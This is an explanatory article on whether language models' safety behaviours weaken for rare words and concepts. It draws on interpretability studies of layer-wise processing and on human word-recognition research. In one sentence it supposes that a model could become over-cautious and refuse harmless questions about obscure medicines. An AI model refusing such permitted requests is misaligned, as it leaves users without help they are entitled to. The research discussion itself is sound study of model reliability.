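# Are AI safety behaviors less reliable for rare concepts?

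## What is being claimed when rare concepts are said to be less safe?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this further training is for safety, and is meant to make the model refuse requests that would help someone do harm, admit when it does not know something, and give sensible judgments on moral and practical questions. The model learns all this from examples, and some words, facts, languages and situations occur millions of times in training while others hardly occur at all.

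One hypothesis is that, as a model processes text, it works out rare concepts later and less completely than common ones. This would make its refusals, honesty and value judgments less reliable when rare concepts are involved.

Suppose two users who take the blood thinner warfarin each ask a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe to take with it. Both mean ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, so a good answer warns them and suggests talking to a pharmacist or doctor. One user calls the painkiller Advil, a famous brand, and the other uses a little-known brand name sold in only one country. If only the first user gets the warning, the rare name has something to do with the failure, but it could have caused it in several ways.

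### How a sentence passes through a model

A model takes in text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word usually breaks into several pieces that also occur in other words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and sends it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received:

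$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that arrives at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer adds. The running vector is called the residual stream. Researchers associate this view of the models with Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and begins the next forward pass.

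Because every layer adds to the same stream, researchers can take the vector from a middle layer and decode it as though it came from the last one. The logit lens does this with the model's own final decoding step. It is simple and often misleading. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often returned the input token itself in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens first applies a small learned correction, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

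$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training fits the correction to the model's own final prediction, whether or not that prediction is right, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

One example in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) is the unfinished sentence "The Statue of Liberty is located in". The model's first layers mostly combine neighboring tokens, so that "Statue", "of" and "Liberty" together represent one monument. The next layers add features, such as that the monument is a landmark and that a place name should follow. At this point a tuned lens on the last token might still show "the", since common words dominate the predictions of early layers. Place names move up the ranking in the second half of the network, and the last layers refine the prediction until "New" ranks first.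 The model then produces "York" and "City" in two more forward passes. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

The division into four stages comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who deleted and swapped layers to see what failed. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and expect particular kinds of token to follow a different pattern.

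Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, turned lateness into a number. They start from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the word that actually occurs. Reading the surprisal $s_i$ after every layer $i$ gives a curve, and the resolution depth $D$ is the average position at which the curve changes:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

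The position $v_i$ runs from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. In a hypothetical model with four layers, one word's surprisal from bottom to top might be 10, 4, 2, 2, 2 and another's 10, 9, 8, 4, 2. Both end at 2, so the words are equally predictable to the model, but their resolution depths are 0.19 and 0.59.

### The size of the long tail

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from 1961, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. If the law held exactly, "of" would occur 34,986 times and "and" 23,324 times, so the fit is loose.

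If a vocabulary of 50,000 items followed the law exactly, the item at rank 10,000 would account for only one in about 114,000 occurrences. But there are so many such items that together they make up a meaningful share of the text. The table compares the shares the law predicts with those Gupta and colleagues counted in English Wikipedia using four models' tokenizers.

| Frequency rank | Share under an exact Zipf's law | Share of tokens in English Wikipedia |
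|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 26% | 23–25% |
| 11–100 | 20% | 16–20% |
| 101–1,000 | 20% | 16–21% |
| Above 1,000 | 34% | 35–40% |

Many words beyond rank 1,000 are ordinary, so the cutoff for rare words could be moved to rank 10,000. Words beyond that rank would still make up 14% of all occurrences if Zipf's law held exactly. The real share is probably lower, because frequency falls faster among very infrequent words. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* gives them an exponent above two, compared with about one for common words. Even so, if a weakness affected only rare items, users would run into it every day, each with a different item.

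### What can be rare

The word "rare" has at least five meanings in this debate, and something can be rare in one sense but not another. Both tokens and whole words or names can be rare, but a rare name often consists of common tokens. In medicine those tokens carry meaning, since many drug names share an ending with others in their class. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested models on invented drug names and found that familiar endings alone led them to treat the names as real members of a drug class. Even "tablecillin" could pass for a plausible drug. A model can thus infer a lot, rightly or wrongly, from a name that never occurred in its training.

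An entity or fact can be rare even when its name is common, and vice versa. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes a prescription-checking app for Bangladesh whose dictionary has 27,880 brand names for only 1,682 ingredients. Most of those names must be obscure outside the country, even when the ingredient is known worldwide. Facts about combinations have an even longer tail of rare cases. The app's interaction table covers 1,697 ingredients, which can form about 1.44 million pairs, and lists interactions for 190,421 of those pairs. Two well-known medicines can easily form a pair that hardly any texts discuss.

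Some facts about a drug can also be rarer than others. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, compared the conditions a drug treats with its contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take it. For 574 drugs, they checked whether Wikipedia or a sample of research abstracts mentioned each condition. The texts mentioned 29% of the conditions the drugs treat and 16% of the contraindications. Because the comparison is between facts about the same drug, how well known the drug's name is cannot explain the gap.

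Languages differ in frequency too. A question about Advil written in Khmer contains a famous brand in a language with little training text. Finally, a situation can be rare even though every word used to describe it is common. For example, a ship's cook might ask about Advil for a crewmate who took warfarin this morning, hit his head an hour ago and will not reach a port for four days.

All five concern the model's input, but an output can also be rare. A model might give a dangerous answer to the plain Advil question once in a million samples. If ten million people asked it, about ten would get a dangerous answer. If only ten people asked about the obscure brand and the model failed a fifth of the time, the expected number would be two. The hypothesis is about the high failure rate on the rare question. Rare failures on the common question need separate estimation methods and could occur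 even if the hypothesis were false.

### Two kinds of lateness

"Late" is also ambiguous. A model can learn something late in training, or a trained model can compute something late in a forward pass. The link between rarity and late learning is fairly direct. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 300 billion tokens and measured its surprisal at individual tokens in held-out text throughout training. Surprisal typically stayed flat, dropped within a short stretch of training, then levelled off. The drop came early for frequent tokens and substantially later for rare ones.

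Late learning does not entail late processing, since a finished model might retrieve a late-learned fact in its first few layers. But the two do go together to some extent. Belrose and colleagues used 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B to find when in training the model's answer to each multiple-choice question stopped changing, and compared this with the layer at which the answer stopped changing in the finished model. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. However, they did not sort the questions by frequency, and a hard question could be late in both senses even if its content is common.

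### The hypothesis as a chain

Laid out in full, the hypothesis has five links:

1. Rare concepts settle in later layers than common ones.
2. Some of them are still incomplete at the last layer.
3. The decision to refuse, to admit ignorance or to make a judgment reads the concept at particular layers.
4. The signal it reads there is therefore weaker for rare concepts.
5. The model's behavior is therefore less reliable.

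The claim about late settling fails if rare and common words settle at the same depth once they are equally predictable. Riccio and Maturo give some reason to doubt the claim. When they compared words of similar surprisal, the words that settled late were more frequent than those that settled early in 65 of 80 combinations of model and text collection, and many were words like "and" and "in". The models they tested are small and old by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. A lens also shows which word the model is about to write, whereas the brand name in the medicine question is a word the model reads, and the two may not settle at the same depth.

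Also, a concept that settles late, say at layer 40 of 48, has still settled. Showing that processing was incomplete requires cases where more layers would have changed the result. Even in those cases, a chatbot's answer takes many forward passes, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. If the model writes "this brand contains ibuprofen" before giving advice, it can then work from the common word "ibuprofen".

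There is a general mechanism by which a decision could read information at particular layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into narrow parts of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. If a safety decision reads at layer 20 and the concept arrives at layer 25, the decision is made without it. This part of the argument fails if the decision draws on many layers, or if the model in effect makes it again with each new token. Lad and colleagues found that, except at the first layer, their models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy when layers were deleted or swapped, so a single missed reading in the middle of the network need not change the outcome. Their test concerned next-word prediction, though, and a refusal might depend on fewer parts.

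The signal could also be strong enough without the details. A model may only need to detect that the user is asking about taking a medicine with a blood thinner to advise caution, and the sentence around the brand name makes that clear. The weakness would then matter only where the right behavior depends on which medicine it is.

A weaker signal also doesn't necessarily make behavior worse. If the signal for a common danger is far above the level that triggers a warning, the signal for a rare one can be half as strong and still trigger a warning. A model that becomes more cautious when a concept is unclear would tend to refuse harmless questions about obscure medicines, which is a different fault from giving dangerous advice.

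A chain like this is easy to overrate because each step sounds plausible on its own. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a one-in-three chance of being true. The last step can still be true when the others are false, since unreliable behavior with rare concepts may have other causes.

### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that the model lacks the knowledge. It may never have learned that the foreign brand contains ibuprofen, in which case more processing would not help. Results from Rayeed and colleagues favor this explanation for medicine. Accuracy on questions about what drugs treat rose by 18.3 points from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 14 billion, while accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0 points. But when the models were given a passage that stated the contraindication,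 they used it as well as they used a stated benefit. The questions were about diseases, not pairs of drugs, so the result applies to the warfarin question only by analogy.

A second possibility is a gap in safety training. The model might form a complete representation of the foreign brand early on, but fail to warn about it because its training included warnings only for questions with familiar names. More varied training examples would help in that case, but more layers would not.

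Or the case may be harder for everyone. A pharmacist who has never seen the brand would also be stuck without a reference book. Some of what looks like a defect in models may likewise reflect the text. Across eight collections of English reading data, Riccio and Maturo found that people also spend longer on words that models resolve at greater depth. The effect is small and varies between collections. In the collection where the effect was clearest for GPT-2 models, a typical increase in depth went with 0.6% to 1.3% more reading time.

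Rarity, difficulty and ignorance therefore need separate tests. An obscure brand is rare but easy if the user adds that the box lists ibuprofen. A question about two famous drugs can be common and still hard if the answer depends on dose and kidney function. Adding the ingredient to the question would help under most explanations, so it can't show which one is right. It supplies a missing fact, replaces a word the model processes slowly with one it processes quickly, and brings the question closer to the safety training. A more informative test is to first ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the foreign brand contains. If it answers correctly but still omits the warning when the brand appears in the warfarin question, plain ignorance is no longer a good explanation. Late processing and patchy safety training remain possible, and telling them apart requires examining the model's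 internals.

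## How does rarity affect human recognition and judgment?

Psychologists have known since 1935 that people recognize common words faster than rare ones, a finding called the word frequency effect. In the standard test, lexical decision, participants press one button if a string of letters is a word and another if it is not. Another test, word naming, measures how quickly participants read a word aloud. Frequency typically explains 30–40% of the variation in word recognition tasks, according to Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers's review *The word frequency effect in word processing* (2018).

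In *Decision times in orthographic processing*, English speakers took an average of 776 milliseconds to respond to words of medium frequency and 936 milliseconds for rare ones. Italian speakers took 819 and 920 milliseconds. Error rates were also higher for rare words, rising from 2.5% to 23% among English speakers and from 2.3% to 13.2% among Italian speakers.

People rarely have to decide whether something is a word, as they do in lexical decision tasks, so researchers also track eye movements during ordinary reading. *Word length and frequency effects on text reading are highly similar* (Kuperman, Schroeder and Gnetov, 2024) analyzed eye movements in 12 alphabetic languages. Readers looked at frequent words more briefly and skipped them more often, and these effects were about equally strong in all the languages, despite large differences in spelling and grammar. But the extra milliseconds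 that a rare word takes in one task do not carry over to another. *The use of eye movement corpora in vocabulary research* (Brysbaert and Drieghe) describes two comparisons in which the time readers spent on a word in a long text correlated only weakly, at 0.24 and 0.29, with lexical decision time for the same word.

### Why the cost follows the logarithm of frequency

Going from one to two occurrences per million words affects recognition time about as much as going from 100 to 200. Psychologists therefore often use the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. Each doubling of frequency adds 0.3 to the score. "Market" scores above 5 and "gloom" below 3.7. In a 50-million-word collection of American subtitles, three quarters of the distinct words occur less than once per million. Many of these words are well known, and Brysbaert and colleagues conclude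 that more than half of the frequency effect lies in this range.

One family of theories explains the word frequency effect by resting activation. In these theories, each word has a unit in memory, and frequent use leaves that unit closer to the level at which the word is recognized. Norris (2013), in *Models of visual word recognition*, objects that most models build in the effect without explaining why it takes the form it does. For example, modelers who train neural networks to read almost always present words in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency, not their actual frequency.

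Murray and Forster (2004) proposed instead that the mind searches its stored words in order, starting with the most common, so recognition time would depend on a word's rank. If every check took equally long and Zipf's law held exactly, halving a word's frequency would double its rank. Each further halving would then add twice as much time as the one before, whereas under a logarithmic rule each halving adds the same amount. Psychologists still debate exactly how recognition time varies with frequency.

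In Norris's own model, the Bayesian Reader, a reader collects noisy samples of the letters and combines them with knowledge of how common each word is. A simplified case with two candidate words, $w$ and $v$, shows where the logarithm comes from. After samples $e_1$ to $e_n$, which together make up the evidence $E$, the odds are:

$$\log\frac{P(w\mid E)}{P(v\mid E)}=\log\frac{P(w)}{P(v)}+\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_t\mid w)}{P(e_t\mid v)}$$

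The first term on the right depends only on how frequent the words are. If $w$ is the correct word, each sample adds some average amount $d$, and the reader responds when the total reaches a threshold $\theta$. The number of samples needed is then roughly:

$$n\approx\frac{\theta-\log\left(P(w)/P(v)\right)}{d}$$

Halving the frequency of $w$ adds $(\log 2)/d$ to the number of samples a reader needs to recognize it, however rare the word already was. On this account, a rare word needs more samples because it starts with a lower prior probability, and it can still be represented in memory as well as a common word. A reader who takes enough samples ends up just as sure of a rare word as of a common one, but a reader who has to stop early will more often mistake it for a common word that looks similar.

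Other researchers doubt that frequency itself makes common words easier to recognize. Common words also tend to be short and learned early in life. Lexical decision studies with thousands of words suggest that length, age of acquisition and similarity to other words each have a separate effect. Brysbaert and colleagues report that frequency explains only about 5–10% of the variation after accounting for these factors.

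Common words also appear in a wider variety of texts. Adelman, Brown and Quesada argued in 2006 that this contextual diversity predicts recognition better than word frequency does. The two measures are so closely correlated that they are hard to separate in ordinary text. In experiments that separated them using new words, people recognized the words faster and more accurately after encountering them in distinct contexts than in repetitive ones. If the same holds for models, a drug name that occurs a thousand times in copies of one price list may be less familiar than its count suggests.

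### Slower recognition and missing knowledge

People may make many errors on rare words because they process them badly or because they never learned them. Brysbaert and colleagues give reasons to take the second explanation seriously. Some rare words, such as "ladle", name familiar things that people seldom mention, and others, such as "reusable", consist of common parts. People recognize many of these as quickly and accurately as common words. In Dutch, the percentage of people who know a word explains about 7% of the variation in response times beyond what frequency and the other known variables explain, and this contribution is largest for rare words.

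People can recognize a word without understanding it. Someone can correctly press "yes" for "kestrel" without knowing that it is a small falcon. Brysbaert and Drieghe describe an experiment in which 40 people read a 12,000-word text in English, their second language. It contained 14 words they did not know, each repeated up to 40 times. Reading times for these words fell over the first 10 to 12 encounters, then leveled off near those for other rare words. The readers had evidently stored something about the new words, but the times do not show how much of the meaning they had learned. Comprehension of longer texts suffers severely when readers do not know 5%, or even 2%, of the words.

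How much a person has read also affects which words are hard to recognize. Readers with small vocabularies show a frequency effect mainly among fairly common words, because they do not know most of the others. Readers with large vocabularies show it most clearly among rare words. Kuperman and Van Dyke (2013) describe a recurring pattern in which the effect is weaker in more proficient readers, and *Vocabulary Knowledge Predicts Lexical Processing* found the same pattern in people with varied educational backgrounds. But *Study 2.3*, a thesis chapter on lexical decision, cites two studies that found the opposite. Differences in experience may explain some of the disagreement. In a simulation by Monaghan and colleagues, the frequency effect first grew as a network gained practice and later shrank.

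### Rare targets and the decision criterion

People can miss more targets when the targets are rare, even if they know what to look for. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect in professional baggage screeners too.

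Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, keeping the share of cancers at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

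Signal detection theory offers two explanations for such misses. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how well an observer can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion, $c$, is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. Both follow from the hit rate $H$, the share of targets the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of non-targets the observer reports as targets:

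$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Poor perception lowers $d'$, so hits fall, false alarms rise, or both. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, even though the observer sees just as well as before.

Some strictness about reporting rare events makes sense. If $d'$ is 2 and targets appear in 1% of images, an observer minimizing total errors should set $c$ at about 2.3, and would then miss 90% of the targets but hardly ever raise a false alarm. This policy is terrible for cancer screening, where a miss does much more harm than a second look.

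*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made the criterion much stricter, by 1.80 standardized units (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by only 0.13, and the interval included zero. The criterion shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The mammogram study fits this pattern less well. False positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, but the difference was not statistically significant. Calculated from these rates, $c$ rises from about −0.28 to 0.16, but $d'$ also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.4. These estimates are rough because they are based on 50 cancers and two very different settings.

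Feedback after every trial makes the criterion shift larger, probably because it keeps confirming that "no target" was right. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time can instead become less strict and start counting borderline cases as members of the rare category.

Telling people to be thorough is not enough to fix the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback showing searchers which parts of the image they had not looked at. Telling people to pick the item that most resembled the target did eliminate the effect. But this flags something in every image, and the effect returned when people then had to decide whether the item really was a target.

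Becker and colleagues had more success when they added trials with a target and told participants where it was. This improved detection of rare targets in the ordinary trials without noticeably increasing false alarms. When participants searched for two different letters, though, the benefit went mostly to the letter that appeared more often in the added trials. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier method, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also reduced misses but increased false alarms.

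### Moral judgment in a foreign language

Less fluent processing may also change judgments. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa and colleagues used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man into its path. In one experiment, 18% of participants chose to push him when they read the dilemma in their native language, compared with 44% in a foreign language. When saving the five required only flipping a switch, about 80% chose to flip it in either language. Later meta-analyses, including one by Circi and colleagues in 2021, support a foreign-language effect on moral choices, but a smaller one than these figures suggest.

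Slow reading may not be the cause. A foreign language can also feel emotionally distant, and Hayakawa and colleagues found in 2017 that using one mainly weakened people's reluctance to break moral rules. The effect shows that a judgment can change with the language of the question even when the facts stay the same. It is only weak evidence about rare concepts within a familiar language, because the dilemma uses ordinary words. A different answer also isn't necessarily worse, since philosophers disagree about whether to push the man.

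### What carries over to language models

People can look longer at a rare word or go back to it, whereas a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A rare concept that is still incompletely represented at the last layer would resemble a word that a reader has to identify from too few samples. The comparison is imperfect because the Bayesian Reader needs extra samples to deal with noisy input, while a language model receives its tokens exactly. A model can be uncertain about what a rare name means, but not about how the input divides into tokens.

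Human reading times are also an imperfect guide to which words a model predicts poorly. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) discusses earlier work which found that very large models underpredict the time people spend on rare words, perhaps because the models have memorized so much text. The mismatch also occurs in sentences made of common words. In *STRUCTURALCOST* (Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores et al., 2026), people spent an average of 490 milliseconds on the verb in sentences like "The violinist leaves the stage" and 583 milliseconds when a clause such as "that the conductor followed" came before the verb. The surprisal of the tested models reflected only part of this slowdown.

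The low-prevalence effect suggests a different way for a model to fail. If its training contained few harmful requests about some subject, it might understand a new one well but require more evidence before refusing. Testing this requires refusal rates on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones on common subjects. If the rates for rare subjects are 80% and 2%, $d'$ is about 2.9 for both common and rare subjects, and only the criterion differs. If they are 80% and 25%, $d'$ falls to about 1.5 for rare subjects, which means the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

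## Do language models settle on rare words later in the forward pass?

The most direct evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tracked how a model's best guess at the next token changes from layer to layer. They tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, released between 2019 and 2024. They gave each model passages from English Wikipedia cut off at a random word, such as "The Malcolm Baronetcy, of Balbedie and". After every layer, they used the tuned lens to read the top-ranked token and noted how common that token is in Wikipedia.

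In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the most common thousand rose from about 10% of early guesses to roughly 40% by the last layer.

By the final layer, Pythia had replaced almost 80% of the first-layer guesses that were among the ten most common tokens, and nearly all of those outside the hundred most common. These figures imply that the first layer's top guess matched the final prediction in about 15% of passages, and that the matching token was nearly always a very common one. The first layer's top guess was already correct in this sense in close to half of the cases where the model ended up predicting one of the ten most common tokens, but almost never when it ended up predicting a rarer token.

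### Guessing without context

Common words are the safest guess for a system with no information about the passage, so these results don't necessarily show that models process common words before rare ones. Gupta and colleagues explain their own results this way. In their account, the first layers have gathered little context and cannot yet draw on the factual knowledge stored in the middle layers, so their predictions depend on how often each token occurs.

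The delay for rare words can then arise even if the model handles them perfectly well. As in Norris's account of human word recognition, a rare word starts with lower odds and needs more evidence to overtake its rivals. In a language model, the evidence comes from successive layers instead of successive samples. Suppose the right word is "glockenspiel", that it is 1,000 times rarer than some common rival, and that each layer extracts enough context to multiply the odds in its favor by four. It overtakes the rival after five layers, while a word only ten times rarer than the rival would do so after two. Real layers don't contribute equal amounts of evidence, but in this example each layer provides as much evidence for the rarer word as for the less rare one, and after 20 layers the model is practically certain of the right word in either case.

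The first layers do use a little context, mostly the previous word. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, compared surprisal at each layer with surprisal from a bigram model, which predicts a word from only the word before it, and from OPT-66B, the best predictor they tested. The deeper the layer, the less its surprisal resembled the bigram model's (a correlation of −0.92 between depth and resemblance) and the more it resembled OPT-66B's (0.95). An early layer can therefore guess "the" after "of" without understanding the passage, because "the" often follows "of".

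### Hard choices between common words

Gupta and colleagues also sorted predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages per category for each model. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. At layer 10, the top guess matched the final prediction almost twice as often when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

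Measuring when a word first becomes the top prediction favors common words. If a model puts "the" on top by default, "the" counts as settling early in every passage where it is also the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured when each word reached the top and stayed there, and found the same order. This addresses the default guesses, but the comparison still cannot isolate frequency, because function words are not only common but also easy to predict from grammar.

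Gupta and colleagues' results on facts partly fit the hypothesis. When the answer was a single token, it first became the top prediction around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. When the answer had several tokens, the first of them took until about layer 25 in both models. Rare names usually break into several tokens, so a model might well settle on the first token of a rare name in a later layer than it would for a common name. But Gupta and colleagues did not sort facts by frequency, and an answer with several tokens, such as "New York City", can be very common. These figures also cover only correct answers. In wrong answers with two tokens, the second token again settled in an earlier layer than the first, so an answer can settle in the usual order and still be wrong.

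Models can also settle late on a choice between very common words. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with the options A, B, C and D, the models typically moved the four letters into the top ranks in the first half of the network and chose between them in the second half. When Pythia classified the sentiment of a text, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, whichever answer was right.

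Gupta and colleagues confirmed these two phases without relying on a lens. They took the internal vector from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late layer. All the possible answers are common tokens, so rarity cannot explain why the choice came late.

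A tempting wrong answer can also delay the right one. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested 18 language models with up to 405 billion parameters on questions with and without a tempting wrong answer. For example, Chicago competes with Springfield as the capital of Illinois, but Marseille hardly competes with Paris as the capital of France. They recorded the layer from which a model consistently preferred the correct answer. On average, this layer came later when there was a tempting wrong answer, even if the question used only familiar words, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. However, the measure mixes delay with error, because a model that never preferred the correct answer received the maximum score.

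Rarity may matter partly because a rare correct answer often competes with a better-known rival. On the capitals, OLMo 2 13B favored the big city in its middle layers and then switched to the capital. GPT-2 never switched, and Llama 3.1 405B favored the capital throughout. The largest models also settled on answers earlier in general, and a rival delayed them less. A delay found in a small model may therefore be much shorter in a large one.

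The depth at which a word settles also depends on where it occurs. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) describes two positions in the same text where GPT-2 XL's final guess for the next word was "artist". The guess stopped changing after layer 25 of 48 at one position and after layer 40 at the other. Word frequency cannot explain the difference, because the predicted word is the same.

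Their main finding is that a model fixes its top candidates in order. The first-ranked token stops changing first, then the second, then the third. A similar but weaker order appeared in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, which could not have learned which words are common. A rare word that ends up as the second or third choice would therefore tend to settle late even if rarity itself made no difference.

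One of their results does connect late settling with unreliability. When GPT-2 XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if that second choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only in the last layer. But difficult passages could cause both late settling and errors, and the comparison does not account for word frequency.

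### Rare and common words that are equally predictable

Recording when a word reaches the top ignores how its probability changed along the way. The resolution depth of Riccio and Maturo takes every change into account. In a model with five layers, the changes have the positions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose a rare word's surprisal starts at 14 and then falls to 8, 4, 3, 2 and 2. The changes are 6, 4, 1, 1 and 0, so its resolution depth is:

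$$D=\frac{0.1\times 6+0.3\times 4+0.5\times 1+0.7\times 1+0.9\times 0}{6+4+1+1+0}=\frac{3}{12}=0.25$$

A common word might start at 3 and then go to 3, 4, 5, 3 and 2. Its changes are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 1, so its resolution depth is 3.1 / 5 = 0.62. After the first layer the common word is much more probable than the rare one, which matches what Gupta and colleagues found. It still resolves later, because its probability falls and then recovers in the second half of the network. Common words can therefore dominate the early guesses and still settle later than rare ones.

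Riccio and Maturo calculated resolution depth for 81,957 words from their eight reading collections, using ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. More surprising words tended to resolve later. The correlation was positive in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and collection, although it never exceeded 0.44. On average, rare words are more surprising, so they probably also resolve somewhat later.

The pattern changes when the words are equally surprising. Riccio and Maturo split the words into ten groups by final surprisal and, within each group, compared the fifth that resolved latest with the fifth that resolved earliest. The late words were more frequent in 65 of the 80 combinations and shorter in 74. Function words made up a median of 55% of the late words and 50% of the early ones. This suggests that a rare word resolves late when it is hard to predict, and that its rarity adds no further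 delay.

The 80 comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same texts and closely related models. Matching words by surprisal also means the rare words come from more helpful contexts. For a rare word to be as predictable as "and", something in the text must point strongly to it, as "Agatha" points to "Christie". If that clue is the previous word, the first layers can already use it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how quickly a model settles on a rare word that only the wider context supports.

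Riccio and Maturo suggest that late words are those that can be predicted from the wider context but not from the nearby context alone. Conjunctions and prepositions that begin a new phrase are often late words. For GPT-2 XL on one collection of news articles, "the" was among the most common words in both the early and the late group, so a model can settle on the same word early in one sentence and late in another.

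### What reading times add

Riccio and Maturo predicted reading times from surprisal, word length, frequency and other known influences, then added resolution depth to see how much the predictions improved. They improved by 0.26 millinats per word (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40), only about 2% of what surprisal contributes. A millinat is a thousandth of a nat, a unit of log-likelihood.

The gain disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained models did not show it. Resolution depth therefore seems to reflect something models learn, not just a quirk of their architecture. But GPT-2's gain came from one collection and Pythia's from another. When the researchers treated the eight collections as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was 0.07, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.56, so a new collection could easily show no gain.

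Word frequency is unlikely to explain the slower reading. The analysis adjusts for frequency, and among equally surprising words, those settled on late were mostly the more common ones.

Kuribayashi and colleagues provide better support for the idea that rare words depend on later layers. In models with up to 66 billion parameters, they found that surprisal from earlier layers often predicted how long people look at a word better than surprisal from the last layer did, especially for long and infrequent words. They connect this with earlier evidence that large models predict rare words better than people seem to. If so, later layers do a lot to improve predictions of rare words. This fits the first link in the hypothesis but not the second, because it suggests that the models finish processing rare words and may even do so better than human readers.

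Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that later layers better matched slower human measures, such as a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a simpler explanation for the match between early layers and reading times, one that doesn't require people and models to go through the same stages. They found that reading times correlate most strongly with the frequencies of single words and word pairs, which are also the statistics that early layers resemble most.

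### How reliable the lenses are

Most of these findings depend on a lens, and the two lenses give opposite results for the first layers. When Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens, most early-layer predictions were tokens outside the thousand most common. They attribute this to a failed readout. Nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside the top thousand, so a garbled readout will usually produce one of those tokens.

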